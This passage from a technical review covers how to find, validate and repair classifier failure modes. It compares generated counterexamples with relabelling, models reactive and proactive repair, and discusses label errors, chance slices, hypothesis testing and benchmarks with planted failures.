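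To collect enough confident errors, they used two programs that alter a text until the classifier changes its label. One replaces words with similar ones, and the other changes characters, as in "looved" for "loved". They set the threshold for a confident error at 0.65.

A paid participant or the language model GPT-3.5 then did three things:

1. Abstraction: compare the original text with the altered one and suggest a pattern that explains this error and others like it.
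2. Extrapolation: suggest a different pattern, on the same topic, that might also make the classifier fail.
3. Generation: write a new example that fits one of these hypotheses, and label it.

In one film review, the program had changed "haphazard" to "thoughtless". A participant suggested that "haphazard" can describe something intentional while "thoughtless" cannot, and wrote a new review that used both words. For the extrapolation, the participant guessed that swapping "bad" for "evil" might also cause errors, and wrote a review calling a film's computer effects "straight up evil". GPT-3.5's extrapolation concerned the word "hypocrite", but its new review described a hypocritical character at length without clearly judging the film, so the right label is unclear.

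The new examples came to 2% of the training set (73 for MRPC, 500 for IMDB and 2,095 for QNLI), half from abstraction and half from extrapolation. The baseline added the same number of confident errors with their correct labels in one batch, whereas Han and colleagues retrained after each batch and searched again.

The procedure turns a hypothesis into training examples without checking whether the classifier fails on them. A false hypothesis therefore uses up part of the budget, and nobody learns that it was false.

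### How many confident errors each approach removed

The 2024 version of the paper gives the averages in the first two columns of the table. These averages are close to those obtained by pooling the errors from all the tests, so tests with many errors count for more. The last two columns use the same counts but give each test equal weight.

| Source of new examples | BERT, 2024 average | Llama 2, 2024 average | BERT, tests weighted equally | Llama 2, tests weighted equally |
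|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | 11.10% | 7.08% | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| People | 14.10% | 17.45% | 18.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.74% | 22.00% | 19.5% | 27.3% |

In the version published in 2025, Lippmann and colleagues switched to weighting every test equally in their main comparison. Across both classifiers, they report a fall of 21.68% with people's examples and 23.43% with GPT-3.5's. The choice of average affects the results for people's examples most. On BERT, these examples were only three percentage points ahead of relabelling in the 2024 averages, but nearly ten points ahead with equal weighting.

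The individual counts vary far more than the averages suggest.

| Task and classifier | Alteration | Original | Relabelling | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, BERT | Words | 952 | 911 | 418 | 851 |
| MRPC, BERT | Characters | 936 | 898 | 802 | 882 |
| MRPC, Llama 2 | Words | 301 | 277 | 144 | 149 |
| MRPC, Llama 2 | Characters | 293 | 268 | 140 | 164 |
| IMDB, BERT | Words | 1,882 | 1,732 | 1,518 | 1,241 |
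| IMDB, BERT | Characters | 1,682 | 1,621 | 1,412 | 1,448 |
| IMDB, Llama 2 | Words | 892 | 781 | 658 | 604 |
| IMDB, Llama 2 | Characters | 810 | 742 | 702 | 689 |
| QNLI, BERT | Words | 1,923 | 1,796 | 2,028 | 1,536 |
| QNLI, BERT | Characters | 2,597 | 1,907 | 2,325 | 1,746 |
| QNLI, Llama 2 | Words | 879 | 856 | 857 | 741 |
| QNLI, Llama 2 | Characters | 952 | 929 | 924 | 890 |

GPT-3.5's examples beat relabelling in all 12 tests. People's examples beat relabelling in nine, and did better than GPT-3.5's in all four MRPC tests. With 73 examples, people cut BERT's confident errors on altered words from 952 to 418, while GPT-3.5 cut them only to 851.

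On QNLI, however, relabelling worked better than people's examples with BERT under both kinds of alteration, and people's examples raised the number of errors on altered words by 5%. Lippmann and colleagues read the responses and found that several participants had not fully understood the task. Relabelling avoids this risk because nobody has to explain the error. Its average also depends on QNLI, because 690 of the 1,107 confident errors it removed from BERT came from the QNLI test with altered characters.

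The human study involved 168 participants and cost $1,072, while GPT-3.5 produced an equivalent number of hypotheses and examples for $46. Relabelling cost nothing extra because the validation data already had labels. A developer with only unlabelled inputs would have to pay to find errors under either approach, since both start from them.

### What the counts measure

The averages describe confident errors on texts that a program has altered to fool the classifier, not errors in ordinary use. Accuracy on unaltered text stayed within one percentage point of the original with examples from either people or GPT-3.5.

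Many of the errors no longer counted after retraining probably remained, but with lower confidence. When the program could alter the words of film reviews, retraining on GPT-3.5's examples raised BERT's accuracy only from 10.2% to 10.4%, a gain of about 30 reviews out of 12,500, but its confident errors fell by 641. On MRPC, retraining on people's examples reduced confident errors by 534 but raised accuracy under attack by only about three percentage points, or 55 sentence pairs. Han and colleagues also saw confidence fall before the labels became correct. Lower confidence is still useful if someone checks low-confidence predictions, but it doesn't correct the errors.

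The comparison is also somewhat noisy. The programs search for alterations that fool the classifier under attack, so each retrained classifier was tested on different texts. Lippmann and colleagues give one count per test, without a range over repeated training runs, so a difference as small as 856 against 857 is not meaningful.

Some of the errors may be correct answers, because altering a text can change its true label. Lippmann and colleagues inspected 100 altered texts and found none whose true label had changed, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. They praise a participant who noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible verse, but such a change alters what the sentence says, so its original label may no longer apply.

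The baseline could have been stronger too. BERT made 1,882 confident errors on the altered IMDB test set. The validation set was the same size, so it probably contained far more than 500 errors to relabel. An equal budget allows a fair comparison of value per training example, but a developer who already has the labels would have no reason to stop at 500 or to skip a second round.

### Do the hypotheses matter, or just the extra text?

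GPT-3.5 is more capable than either classifier, so any varied, well-labelled examples it wrote might have helped. The experiment lacks the control needed to measure how much the hypotheses contribute, in which GPT-3.5 would write the same number of ordinary examples without seeing any errors. Lippmann (2026) hypothesizes that targeted examples reduce confident errors more than untargeted ones in *Synthetic Data for Robust Language Modeling*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the same experiment, but describes no baseline for it other than relabelling.

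A preliminary test with planted failures comes closer to comparing the two methods. Lippmann and colleagues removed film reviews that contained certain positive or negative words, then trained an older kind of neural network on the rest. They wrote hypotheses that described each gap in the training data exactly, had a language model generate matching reviews, and retrained the network.

| Reviews removed from training | Reviews left | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Fall |
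|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25,000 | 1,725 | 784 | 55% |
| Random reviews | 2,500 | 3,785 | 2,593 | 31% |
| Reviews with listed positive words | 2,439 | 4,607 | 1,201 | 74% |
| Reviews with listed negative words | 3,138 | 4,394 | 845 | 81% |
| Reviews with words from both lists | 2,438 | 9,231 | 2,331 | 75% |

Errors fell much more when the training data had a planted gap than when the researchers had removed a similar number of reviews at random, which suggests that a correct hypothesis helps. But errors also fell by more than half in the network with no planted gap, so the extra reviews can greatly reduce errors even without a known gap to fill. Because the researchers knew what they had removed, the test doesn't show whether someone who had to guess would do as well.

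*DISCERN*'s results suggest that the words themselves play a small role, since examples generated from sample texts alone produced most of its gains on two of its three tasks. Dobhal and Singh (2026), in *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, ran the kind of control that the text experiment lacks, although on a different task, outlining camouflaged animals in photographs. They divided 4,040 unlabelled photographs into 75 clusters, found the clusters where the model was least certain, and added 1,000 generated images that resembled them. They compared this with adding 1,000 generated images chosen at random.

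Targeting raised the score by 0.0024 across eight training runs, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the models scored about 0.70. The researchers had decided in advance to count a difference as real only if it exceeded twice the variation between runs, in this case 0.0069, so this gain did not qualify. Instead of uncertainty, they also tried using each cluster's true error rate, which no developer would know, but that did not help either. Favouring the clusters where the model was most certain gave a slightly higher average score, though the difference was still within the noise.

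Targeting had also concentrated the images in a few clusters. Dobhal and Singh separated the two effects by keeping the concentration the same and changing only which clusters received the images. In a similar control for text, GPT-3.5 would write hypotheses about randomly chosen predictions instead of errors.

This result does not apply directly to hypotheses in words. The generator painted new backgrounds around existing animals, so it could not add a kind of animal that was missing from the data. The method also targeted uncertain predictions rather than confident errors. Other evidence favours targeting. *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (Li et al., 2025) reports that language models trained on data built from questions that had made them fail consistently did better on safety, honesty and mathematics than models trained on general machine-written data. It is not yet known whether targeted text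 works better than untargeted text for classifiers, or by how much.

### Why fixing errors one at a time takes so long

Chang and colleagues instead ask how long it would take to fix every failure. They imagine a deployed model that fails in M rare scenarios. In each round, users meet one scenario at random, and if the model fails, the developer attempts a repair.

A reactive developer tries to fix only the scenario that failed and succeeds with probability p_R. A proactive developer identifies the factor behind the failure, such as "yield to public service vehicles", and tries to fix every scenario that involves it. The scenarios fall into K groups of equal size, one for each factor. A proactive attempt fixes the whole group with probability p_P and otherwise fixes nothing. Chang and colleagues assume that p_P is lower than p_R, because a broad repair is harder.

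Suppose s scenarios remain unfixed. The next round hits one of them with probability s/M, and the repair then succeeds with probability p_R. The expected wait for the next successful repair is therefore M/(s · p_R) rounds. Adding up the waits from s = M down to s = 1 gives

expected reactive rounds = (M / p_R) · H_M

where H_M is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M. The same reasoning applied to groups gives

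expected proactive rounds = (K / p_P) · H_K

This is a version of the coupon collector's problem. Someone who collects a set of cards by buying random packets gets new cards quickly at first, then has to buy many packets of duplicates to get the last few.

With M = 1,000 and p_R = 0.9, the reactive developer needs about 8,317 rounds. The first successful repair takes about one round and the last takes about 1,111. The last 100 scenarios take 69% of the rounds. The table shows how a proactive developer with p_P = 0.3 would do.

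| Groups (K) | Scenarios per group | Expected rounds | Expected repair attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 98 | 33 |
| 50 | 20 | 750 | 167 |
| 200 | 5 | 3,919 | 667 |
| 500 | 2 | 11,321 | 1,667 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 24,952 | 3,333 |

With 50 groups, the proactive developer finishes in 750 rounds. With 1,000 groups of one scenario each, the broader repair gains nothing and fails more often, so the reactive developer finishes three times as fast. The two developers take equally long at about 380 groups, or an average of 2.6 scenarios per group. With 50 groups, the proactive developer would finish first even if only 3% of attempts succeeded.

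Each round is one random encounter, and in most rounds the reactive developer has nothing to repair. The reactive developer makes about 1,111 repair attempts, against 167 for the proactive developer with 50 groups. The proactive developer's advantage is therefore about 11 to 1 in waiting time but less than 7 to 1 in work. If a group repair takes more than seven times as much work as a single one, the reactive developer does less work in total but still takes longer.

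The model also tracks the backlog of scenarios that users have encountered but the developer has not yet fixed. With 50 groups, the proactive developer's backlog peaks at about 41 scenarios around round 160, and the reactive developer's peaks at about 39 around round 1,050. The peaks are similar in size, but the proactive developer clears its backlog much sooner.

Chang and colleagues say that the proactive backlog is no worse even when every group has one scenario. But by their own formula, it is worse in that case whenever p_P is lower than p_R. With the same probabilities as before, the formula gives a backlog after 1,000 rounds of about 373 scenarios for the proactive developer and 39 for the reactive one.

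### Testing the assumptions

The first assumption is that all scenarios are equally common. If 100 of the 1,000 scenarios instead account for only 1% of encounters between them, the reactive developer needs about 57,600 rounds to fix everything, up from 8,317. If each of the 50 groups contains two of these rare scenarios, the proactive developer still needs only 750 rounds, because finding a common scenario leads the developer to fix the rare ones in its group. If the rare scenarios form five groups of their own, the proactive developer needs about 3,800.

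Unequal frequencies therefore strengthen the case for proactive repair if the aim is to fix every failure. They make little difference to a reactive developer who wants to reduce the number of failures users encounter. In this example, that developer cuts failures by 90% in about 2,400 rounds, and the remaining 55,000 or so rounds matter mainly when a rare failure could be dangerous.

The next assumption is that each scenario belongs to one group and that the developer can tell which. But in their own example, Chang and colleagues break down a failure to stop for a fire truck at night into yielding to public service vehicles, taking care near flashing lights and driving in low visibility. A developer who sees one such failure does not know which of the three caused it, and may have to fix more than one.

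Their main real-world case, the fatal fire truck collision and the later school bus incident, has the same difficulty. They call the second event a crash, but their source, *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies* (Dnistran, 2025), reports a staged test by The Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against Tesla's driver-assistance software. In all eight runs, the car passed a stopped school bus and struck a child-sized dummy crossing the road, braking too late to avoid it.

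In the 2023 collision, the car hit the fire truck, whereas in the test it hit the dummy, not the bus. The two failures may share a cause, but the first may be a failure to recognise a stationary vehicle and the second a failure to anticipate a pedestrian. A broad enough description can cover any two failures, but they belong in one group for repair only if the same change to the model fixes both.

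The third assumption, that a successful repair fixes the whole group, has the largest effect on the result. Suppose each group repair fixes only 80% of its scenarios, leaving 200 in total to fix one at a time with the reactive developer's success rate of 0.9. Fixing everything then takes about 6,500 rounds instead of 750. Even if only one scenario in each group of 20 is left over, it takes about 5,000. The proactive developer still fixes most scenarios early, but again has to wait for the last few to turn up.

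Repairing a classifier's performance on one group can also harm its performance elsewhere. *Targeted Data Generation* (2023) describes a method that finds groups on which a text classifier does badly and has a language model write new examples for them, with a person involved. The method first estimates how much the new examples would help each group and how much they might hurt performance elsewhere, then chooses which groups to augment. Chang and colleagues' model omits such harm for both developers, but they note that more frequent retraining creates more chances for it, which counts against the reactive approach.

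The model assumes that a failed group repair fixes nothing, not even the scenario that prompted it. This assumption is unfair to the proactive developer, because in practice new examples written for a group would probably fix some of its scenarios.

### When each approach wins

Relabelling is the better choice when errors have little in common, because there is no group to repair. Chang and colleagues also accept it when a broad repair is far harder than a narrow one, when an urgent failure needs a quick fix, and when goals are vague or changing, such as generating memes that people will share. No written requirement specifies what will be popular next month, so users' reactions may be the best guide.

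Relabelling also has an advantage when the people available do not understand the task well, as happened on QNLI. They only have to give the right label, whereas to form a hypothesis they would have to work out why the classifier chose the wrong one. A mistaken explanation can produce many bad examples.

Hypotheses are most useful when several failures share a cause, especially when some are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. They can also reduce the number of labels needed. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022) tested a method in which a developer corrects a model with written instructions that specify when they apply. Matching the improvement from one to seven instructions took up to 100 labelled examples. Training on the examples sometimes introduced new bugs, while the instructions left performance unchanged on inputs they did not apply to. However, the model had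 first learned to follow written corrections, so this saving does not apply to an ordinary classifier, which needs training examples either way.

A developer rarely knows beforehand how many failures share a cause. To find out, they can relabel the observed error, retrain, and test the classifier on a few new examples that fit the hypothesis. If the classifier gets them right, relabelling was enough. If it still gets several wrong, writing examples for the whole group is more likely to be worth the effort.

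## Checking that a reported failure is real and understood

Suppose a search suggests that a classifier often mistakes dogs in snow for wolves. Some of the images labeled "dog" may actually show wolves, the errors may have clustered by chance, or something other than snow may be causing them. Developers should check the labels first, because all the later checks rely on error counts, which wrong labels make inaccurate.

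### Wrong and ambiguous labels

A classifier that correctly identifies a digital watch is marked wrong if the test label is "stopwatch". *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) gives this example from ImageNet and describes three other problems with ImageNet's labels. Some photographs show several objects, such as a shovel beside a tent, but have a label for only one. Some have the label of a similar class, such as "desktop" for a notebook computer. Others have a label that is too general, such as "mushroom" for an agaric.

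Mistakes like these can look like a failure mode. If annotators regularly labeled digital watches as stopwatches, slice discovery would find a group with a high error rate and an obvious shared property. The developer might then retrain a classifier that had identified the watches correctly.

Label errors are more common among apparent failures than in the dataset as a whole, because a good classifier disagrees with wrong labels more often than with right ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models tend to get wrong. For the five most accurate models, 31–37% of the apparent errors were on images that the study's judges considered mislabelled. Correcting for this raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5% to 53.0%. However, on ImageNet-A, another difficult collection, the judges missed almost all the label errors that the study's annotator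 found.

Some inputs have no single right label. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), reviewers graded 196 cases as "no", "maybe" or "clearly". Individual answers matched the average answer 83% of the time, but only half the time when the average was "maybe". *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) leaves examples on which reviewers could not agree out of its corrected accuracy figures. More reviewing does not help if the classes overlap. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that earlier corrections of ImageNet followed its original, flawed class definitions and are inconsistent with one another. For a slice of ambiguous images, the right fix may be to redefine the classes or accept more than one label.

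A developer who rechecks only the examples the classifier seemed to get wrong will bias the corrected error rate downward. Relabelling can turn an apparent error into a correct prediction, but the developer will miss apparent successes that are really errors. Suppose 500 of 10,000 test images have wrong labels. The classifier gives the true class for 300 of them and repeats the wrong label for the other 200, perhaps because its training data contains the same mistake. It also misclassifies 950 of the 9,500 correctly labelled images. The measured error rate is 12.5%, and rechecking only the apparent errors lowers it to 9.5%, although the true rate is 11.5%.

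| Labels corrected | Predictions counted as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,750 | 87.5% |
| Only those on apparent errors | 9,050 | 90.5% |
| All wrong labels | 8,850 | 88.5% |

Rechecking only the apparent errors makes the classifier look two points better than it is. It also hides a real failure mode, the 200 images on which the classifier has learned the annotators' mistake. Rechecking a random sample of 500 apparent successes would reveal the problem with little work. Reviewers would find about 11 wrong labels, so they could estimate about 200 among all 8,750. They should see errors and successes mixed together, without the classifier's answers, which could sway them.

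### Slices that look bad by chance

Now suppose the labels are right and the classifier is wrong on 10% of every kind of input, so it has no bad slices at all. A developer examines 200 slices of 50 inputs each. The average slice contains five errors, but some contain more by luck. The probability that a slice contains at least 10 errors, an error rate of 20% or more, is

sum over k from 10 to 50 of C(50, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(50 − k) ≈ 0.0245

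where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from 50. About 200 × 0.0245, or five slices, will therefore appear to have at least twice the normal error rate. Someone who studies those five may well think of a plausible reason for each.

The most direct remedy is to look for slices in one part of the data and measure their error rates in another. Each of the five slices has only a 2.5% chance of reaching a 20% error rate again on 50 new inputs, so probably none will. Measuring a slice again requires a definition that applies to new inputs, such as a rule, a fitted clustering model or a description in words. The new error rate is also the one to report, even for a real failure, because slices often reach the top of a ranking partly by chance, which makes their original error rates too high on average.

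Another remedy is to require stronger evidence for each slice. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false alarm among 200 slices below 5%, each slice needs a p-value of at most 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. In the example, that takes at least 15 errors out of 50. However, this threshold misses most moderate failures. A slice with a true error rate of 20% would meet it only about 6% of the time, compared with about 95% for a slice with a true rate of 40%.

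The two remedies work better together. The developer can shortlist the slices with at least 10 errors, then collect 200 new inputs for each. If the shortlist has five slices, each must pass at a significance level of 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, which takes at least 31 errors in the 200 new inputs. A slice with a true error rate of 20% has a 56% chance of being shortlisted and, if it is, about a 95% chance of passing.

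The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings to a chosen level q. It ranks the tests by p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect, starting with the smallest. It then finds the last test whose p-value is at most

q × rank / number of tests

and reports that test and all those ranked above it. With 200 slices and q at 0.05, the slice ranked 20th needs a p-value of at most 0.005.

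In their October 2026 study of chest X-rays, Bissoto and colleagues fitted 15 groups on 22,263 images and measured the classifier's performance on 22,281 others. They compared each group with all the images outside it and applied a Bonferroni correction. Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 15 groups, and the share of enlarged hearts detected differed in seven. Among 17 groups defined by recorded facts, accuracy differed in eight and the share detected in six.

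These precautions rule out chance as the main explanation, but new data does not remove the distortion from using the classifier's predictions to form the groups. In the group with the lowest accuracy, nearly every prediction was positive, so the classifier recognised only 2% of the normal hearts.

### Testing a description on new inputs

A slice can pass these tests and still have the wrong description. To test the description, a developer collects new inputs that match it, whether or not they belong to the slice, and measures the error rate on them.

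In a second run of the X-ray study, the researchers used embeddings from a biomedical model. The classifier detected only 17% of the enlarged hearts in one group, which they described as "older patients". They suggest that a person rather than the classifier should assess patients with such characteristics. But the classifier detected 45% of enlarged hearts among all X-rays of patients over 60, close to the overall figure of 47%, so age alone evidently does not explain the group's low detection rate. A hospital that took "older" to mean over 60 would send more than half of the study's X-rays for manual review, although the classifier does only slightly worse on them than on the rest.

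Bissoto and colleagues described each group by the recorded facts that were significantly more or less common inside it than outside. They kept only fairly large differences, roughly equivalent to 50% versus 35%. These descriptions identify what is typical of a group, which may be unrelated to why the classifier fails on it. In the main run, seven of the 15 descriptions included the word "unknown".

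Even a description that works on new inputs may miss the cause. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, test hypotheses about how a language model has changed after an intervention such as retraining. The test has three steps:

1. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses from the old and new versions and writes a hypothesis about how they differ.
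2. A second language model sees the hypothesis, a new prompt and a response from one of the versions, without knowing which. It gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the response fits one version's described behaviour rather than the other's.
3. The hypothesis passes if the scores separate the two versions better than chance, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

The procedure rejects some hypotheses. On one set of prompts, an average of 108 out of 135 hypotheses passed for a model retrained on another model's step-by-step reasoning, while none passed for a model that had been trained to forget Harry Potter.

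The researchers also planted known differences by instructing one version to adopt one of 36 personas. About 99% of the hypotheses passed the statistical test, but only about 65% identified the persona. The rest typically described related but vaguer traits that still separated the versions well, with an average AUROC of 0.90. Pope and colleagues accept that a validated hypothesis need not accurately describe the cause.

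A developer could adapt this test to a classifier's errors. The second language model would receive a description and a new input, then predict whether the classifier misclassifies the input.

### Changing only the named property

To find out whether a property causes errors, a developer has to change that property and nothing else. For example, a developer could edit 500 photographs of dogs to make two versions of each, one with white fur and one with black. The true label is "dog" in both. McNemar's test ignores the pairs on which the classifier is right both times or wrong both times. If it fails only on the white version in b pairs, and only on the black version in c pairs, the test statistic is

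(b − c)² / (b + c)

With b at 45 and c at 15, the statistic is 15. If fur colour made no difference, a value this high would occur about once in 10,000 tests. White fur raises the error rate by (45 − 15) / 500, or six percentage points.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of test for language models that decide whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student. The models answered yes or no, so they were in effect binary classifiers. For each task, another language model read 30 applications and suggested properties that might affect the decision. The system then wrote two versions of many applications for each property and applied McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction. It looked for influences that the models did not mention in their stated reasoning.

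When researchers changed one sentence about religion in 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. They also planted 40 hidden preferences in another model. The method detected 34 of them and got the direction right every time.

Isolating a single property is difficult. A quality check removed 42% of the suggested properties because their two versions also differed in other ways. Even a clean edit can leave the cause unclear. One model favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, but a further test suggested that this was partly an ethnic or cultural preference, not just a preference for multilingual applicants. This kind of test shows only that a property affects decisions, so someone still has to judge whether it should.

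A developer might repaint black fur white in a photograph to test whether white fur causes errors, but the editing itself may cause them. The developer can check for this by repainting the black fur in a slightly different black. If that also causes errors, white fur may not be the cause.

### Why a successful repair is weak evidence

Practitioners rarely test their ideas about a failure before trying to fix it. Of the 18 practitioners Balayn and colleagues studied, three did so, using methods such as finding new images or masking parts of an image to see whether the prediction changed. The others generally treated the fix itself as the test. Only six of the 18 were concerned about confident errors, and many of the more experienced practitioners discussed looking for hidden failures only when the interviewer prompted them.

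A repair can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses and repairs AI models automatically. For a small model that answers questions about sound recordings, the system added a step in which the model checked its answer before committing to it. Accuracy on new questions rose from 43.0% to 60.2%. Yet none of the system's explanations for the original errors passed its tests. The results were inconclusive for two explanations, and the evidence contradicted a third.

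After noticing pacemakers in many of the X-rays in one of their worst groups, Bissoto and colleagues also retrained the classifier with a method that reduces the error of the worst-performing group. They told the method which X-rays belonged to the discovered group but gave it no pacemaker labels. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive and negative cases, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on X-rays with pacemakers.

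This is encouraging but weak evidence. The gain is small, only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, and the researchers report no comparison with retraining on a different group. They also say their analysis does not establish causes. Digitally removing the pacemakers and running the original classifier again would be a more direct test.

The researchers had firmer evidence from an experiment where they planted the cause of the failures themselves. They added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to X-rays so that the marks correlated with the disease label. The method separated all four combinations of the two marks and found performance gaps that an analysis of either mark alone missed. But the researchers had designed the marks to have a strong influence, so real cues may be harder to separate.

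### What people conclude from a slice

If a developer writes the description, its accuracy also depends on what they see in the images. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this with 15 computer science students in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). A neural network had to detect airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli in everyday photographs. Each student looked at 12 sets of 20 images and, for each set, described a kind of image on which the network did badly. The sets came from Domino, from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the network's errors. The students did not know which method had produced each set.

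The researchers counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on matching images than on images of the object in general. They used CLIP to rank photographs by how well they fitted the hypothesis, then checked them by hand and kept up to 40 that matched. They compared the network's accuracy on these with its accuracy on 100 photographs that CLIP had retrieved using only the object's name. Of the 180 hypotheses, 136 had enough matching photographs (at least 15) to be tested.

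| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino roughly doubled the share of correct hypotheses. The difference between PlaneSpot and random errors was not statistically significant. Some individual verdicts are probably wrong, because accuracy measured on 15 images has a standard error of about 12 percentage points when the true accuracy is 70%. The ranking of the three methods stayed the same when the researchers changed the 20-point threshold.

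A clear theme did not make a hypothesis more likely to be correct. For sets from the two algorithms, the number of images that fitted a hypothesis had almost no correlation with whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from those sets.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for errors and so return an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of dogs in snow and 10% of all other dogs. An algorithm could still return 20 pictures of dogs in snow, 15 of them misclassified. The theme is obvious and the description fits every picture, but snow doesn't affect the classifier's error rate.

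The students also disagreed with one another. Three of them saw each set, and all three gave the same hypothesis for only 25% of the sets from the algorithms, such as one showing broccoli on pizza. For 30%, they gave three different hypotheses.

Several students wanted to see more images to check their hypotheses. Tools usually respond to such requests with examples similar to those that prompted the hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues propose showing counter-evidence instead, such as dogs in snow that the classifier labels correctly. This might make people less likely to look only for confirmation.

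### Teaching people a model's errors

A correct description of a failure is useful only if people can apply it to new cases. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigates why an earlier attempt to teach people a language model's failures did not work. People in the earlier study learned descriptions of the questions that GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong, but they did not become more accurate at answering multiple-choice questions with the model's help.

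Stringham and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that there were no patterns to teach. They grouped questions by subject or skill and looked for groups where at least a third of the model's answers were wrong. In mathematics, every subject they examined met this threshold.

Poor descriptions were a more likely cause. The researchers had another AI model rate how well automatically generated descriptions matched the known weak subjects, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect match. The clustering method from the earlier study scored 3.25 at best. A simpler method, which gave a language model all the errors and asked what they had in common, scored close to 4 or higher in several tests. Descriptions that scored 3 often left out important details.

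The earlier study may also have missed a benefit because of how it measured success. Someone can correctly decide not to trust the model and still not know the answer. Stringham and colleagues therefore measured whether people could predict when the model would be wrong. They recruited 20 people, mainly doctoral students and their friends, and used descriptions from the earlier study. Each participant judged the same 20 questions before and after the teaching.

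Predictions improved for 18 of the 20 participants. Accuracy rose on 10 subjects, fell on 4 and stayed the same on 1, counting the questions that matched none of the descriptions as one subject. The table shows some of the largest rises and all four falls.

| Subject | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Questions that matched no description | 0% | 63% |
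| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The declines seem to have happened because people matched questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply. Similarly, someone who has learned that a classifier fails on dogs in snow might distrust it on dogs on white sand. Almost all the subjects that improved were named in the descriptions, which made the matching easy.

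The 20 questions were spread over 15 categories, so the figures for individual subjects are based on few answers. The study also had no comparison group that judged the questions twice without any teaching, so some of the overall improvement may have come from seeing the questions again.

### How tool builders respond

Researchers developing slice discovery methods have often assumed that developers will understand a failure correctly if the slice has a clear theme. D'Eon and colleagues, for instance, judged Spotlight partly by whether its regions had a visible theme. The students' results contradict this assumption, although they also show that good slices help. Automatic descriptions can mislead as well, since Konforti and colleagues give examples of explanations that named the wrong attribute.

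Builders of newer tools reply that a description is only a hypothesis, which the tool itself should test. Before each test, *EvalRx* records the proposed cause, the cases it applies to, the expected direction of the effect, the smallest effect that would count, and the statistical test. The verdict can be "supported", "refuted" or "inconclusive". The system also distinguishes associations from evidence obtained through an intervention. In one test on questions about charts, it made 26 measurements and selected nine for screening, and one survived a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The resulting repair raised accuracy on new questions from 49.2% to 79.7%.

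This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. The system tested its explanations on the same data that had suggested them, and used new cases only to test the repairs. Committing to a hypothesis before testing it offers limited protection if the test reuses the data behind it, because a chance pattern will still be there. Liu and colleagues reused the data because the held-out sets contained few examples of each failure, and pilot runs on those sets had confirmed few explanations. They agree that separate data would be better if there were enough of it.

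Bissoto and colleagues argue instead that a group can be useful even if nobody understands it. Their fitted model can assign each new X-ray to a group, so a hospital could send X-rays from a high-error group to a specialist without knowing what they have in common. But the hospital would find it harder to collect more training images of the same kind, because it would not know what to look for.

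## Estimating what has been missed and when to stop

A developer who has found 45 failure modes may have found nearly all of them or only a small fraction. In a test with planted failures, developers can measure the share a method finds. In a real search, they have to estimate how many remain from how often they find the same ones again. Bansal and Weld's coverage utility does not help with this estimate, because it scores only the errors already found.

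### Scoring a method on planted failures

The classifiers used to test Domino had only one planted slice each, and may also have had other failures. Plumb and colleagues designed SpotCheck to avoid both problems. It generates simple pictures of coloured shapes and trains a neural network to detect squares. Each planted failure is a combination of features, such as a square together with a circle. Training images with that combination carry the wrong label, so the network learns to misclassify them. The researchers check that the network is about 99% accurate on all other images and almost always wrong on the planted groups, so they know the complete list of failures.

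They trained 100 such networks, each with one to three planted failures, and let each discovery method return up to ten groups of images. A group matched a planted failure if at least 80% of the group's images came from that failure. A planted failure counted as found if its matching groups together contained at least 80% of the failure's images. Recall is the share of planted failures found.

They then ran a similar test on photographs from COCO, lowering both thresholds to 50%. The classifiers detected animals, and the planted failures were groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people".

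| Method | Recall, generated images | Groups matching no planted failure, generated images | Recall, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, compresses the classifier's internal features to two numbers per image, adds the classifier's confidence and clusters the result. Barlow fits a decision tree to the features of a separate network.

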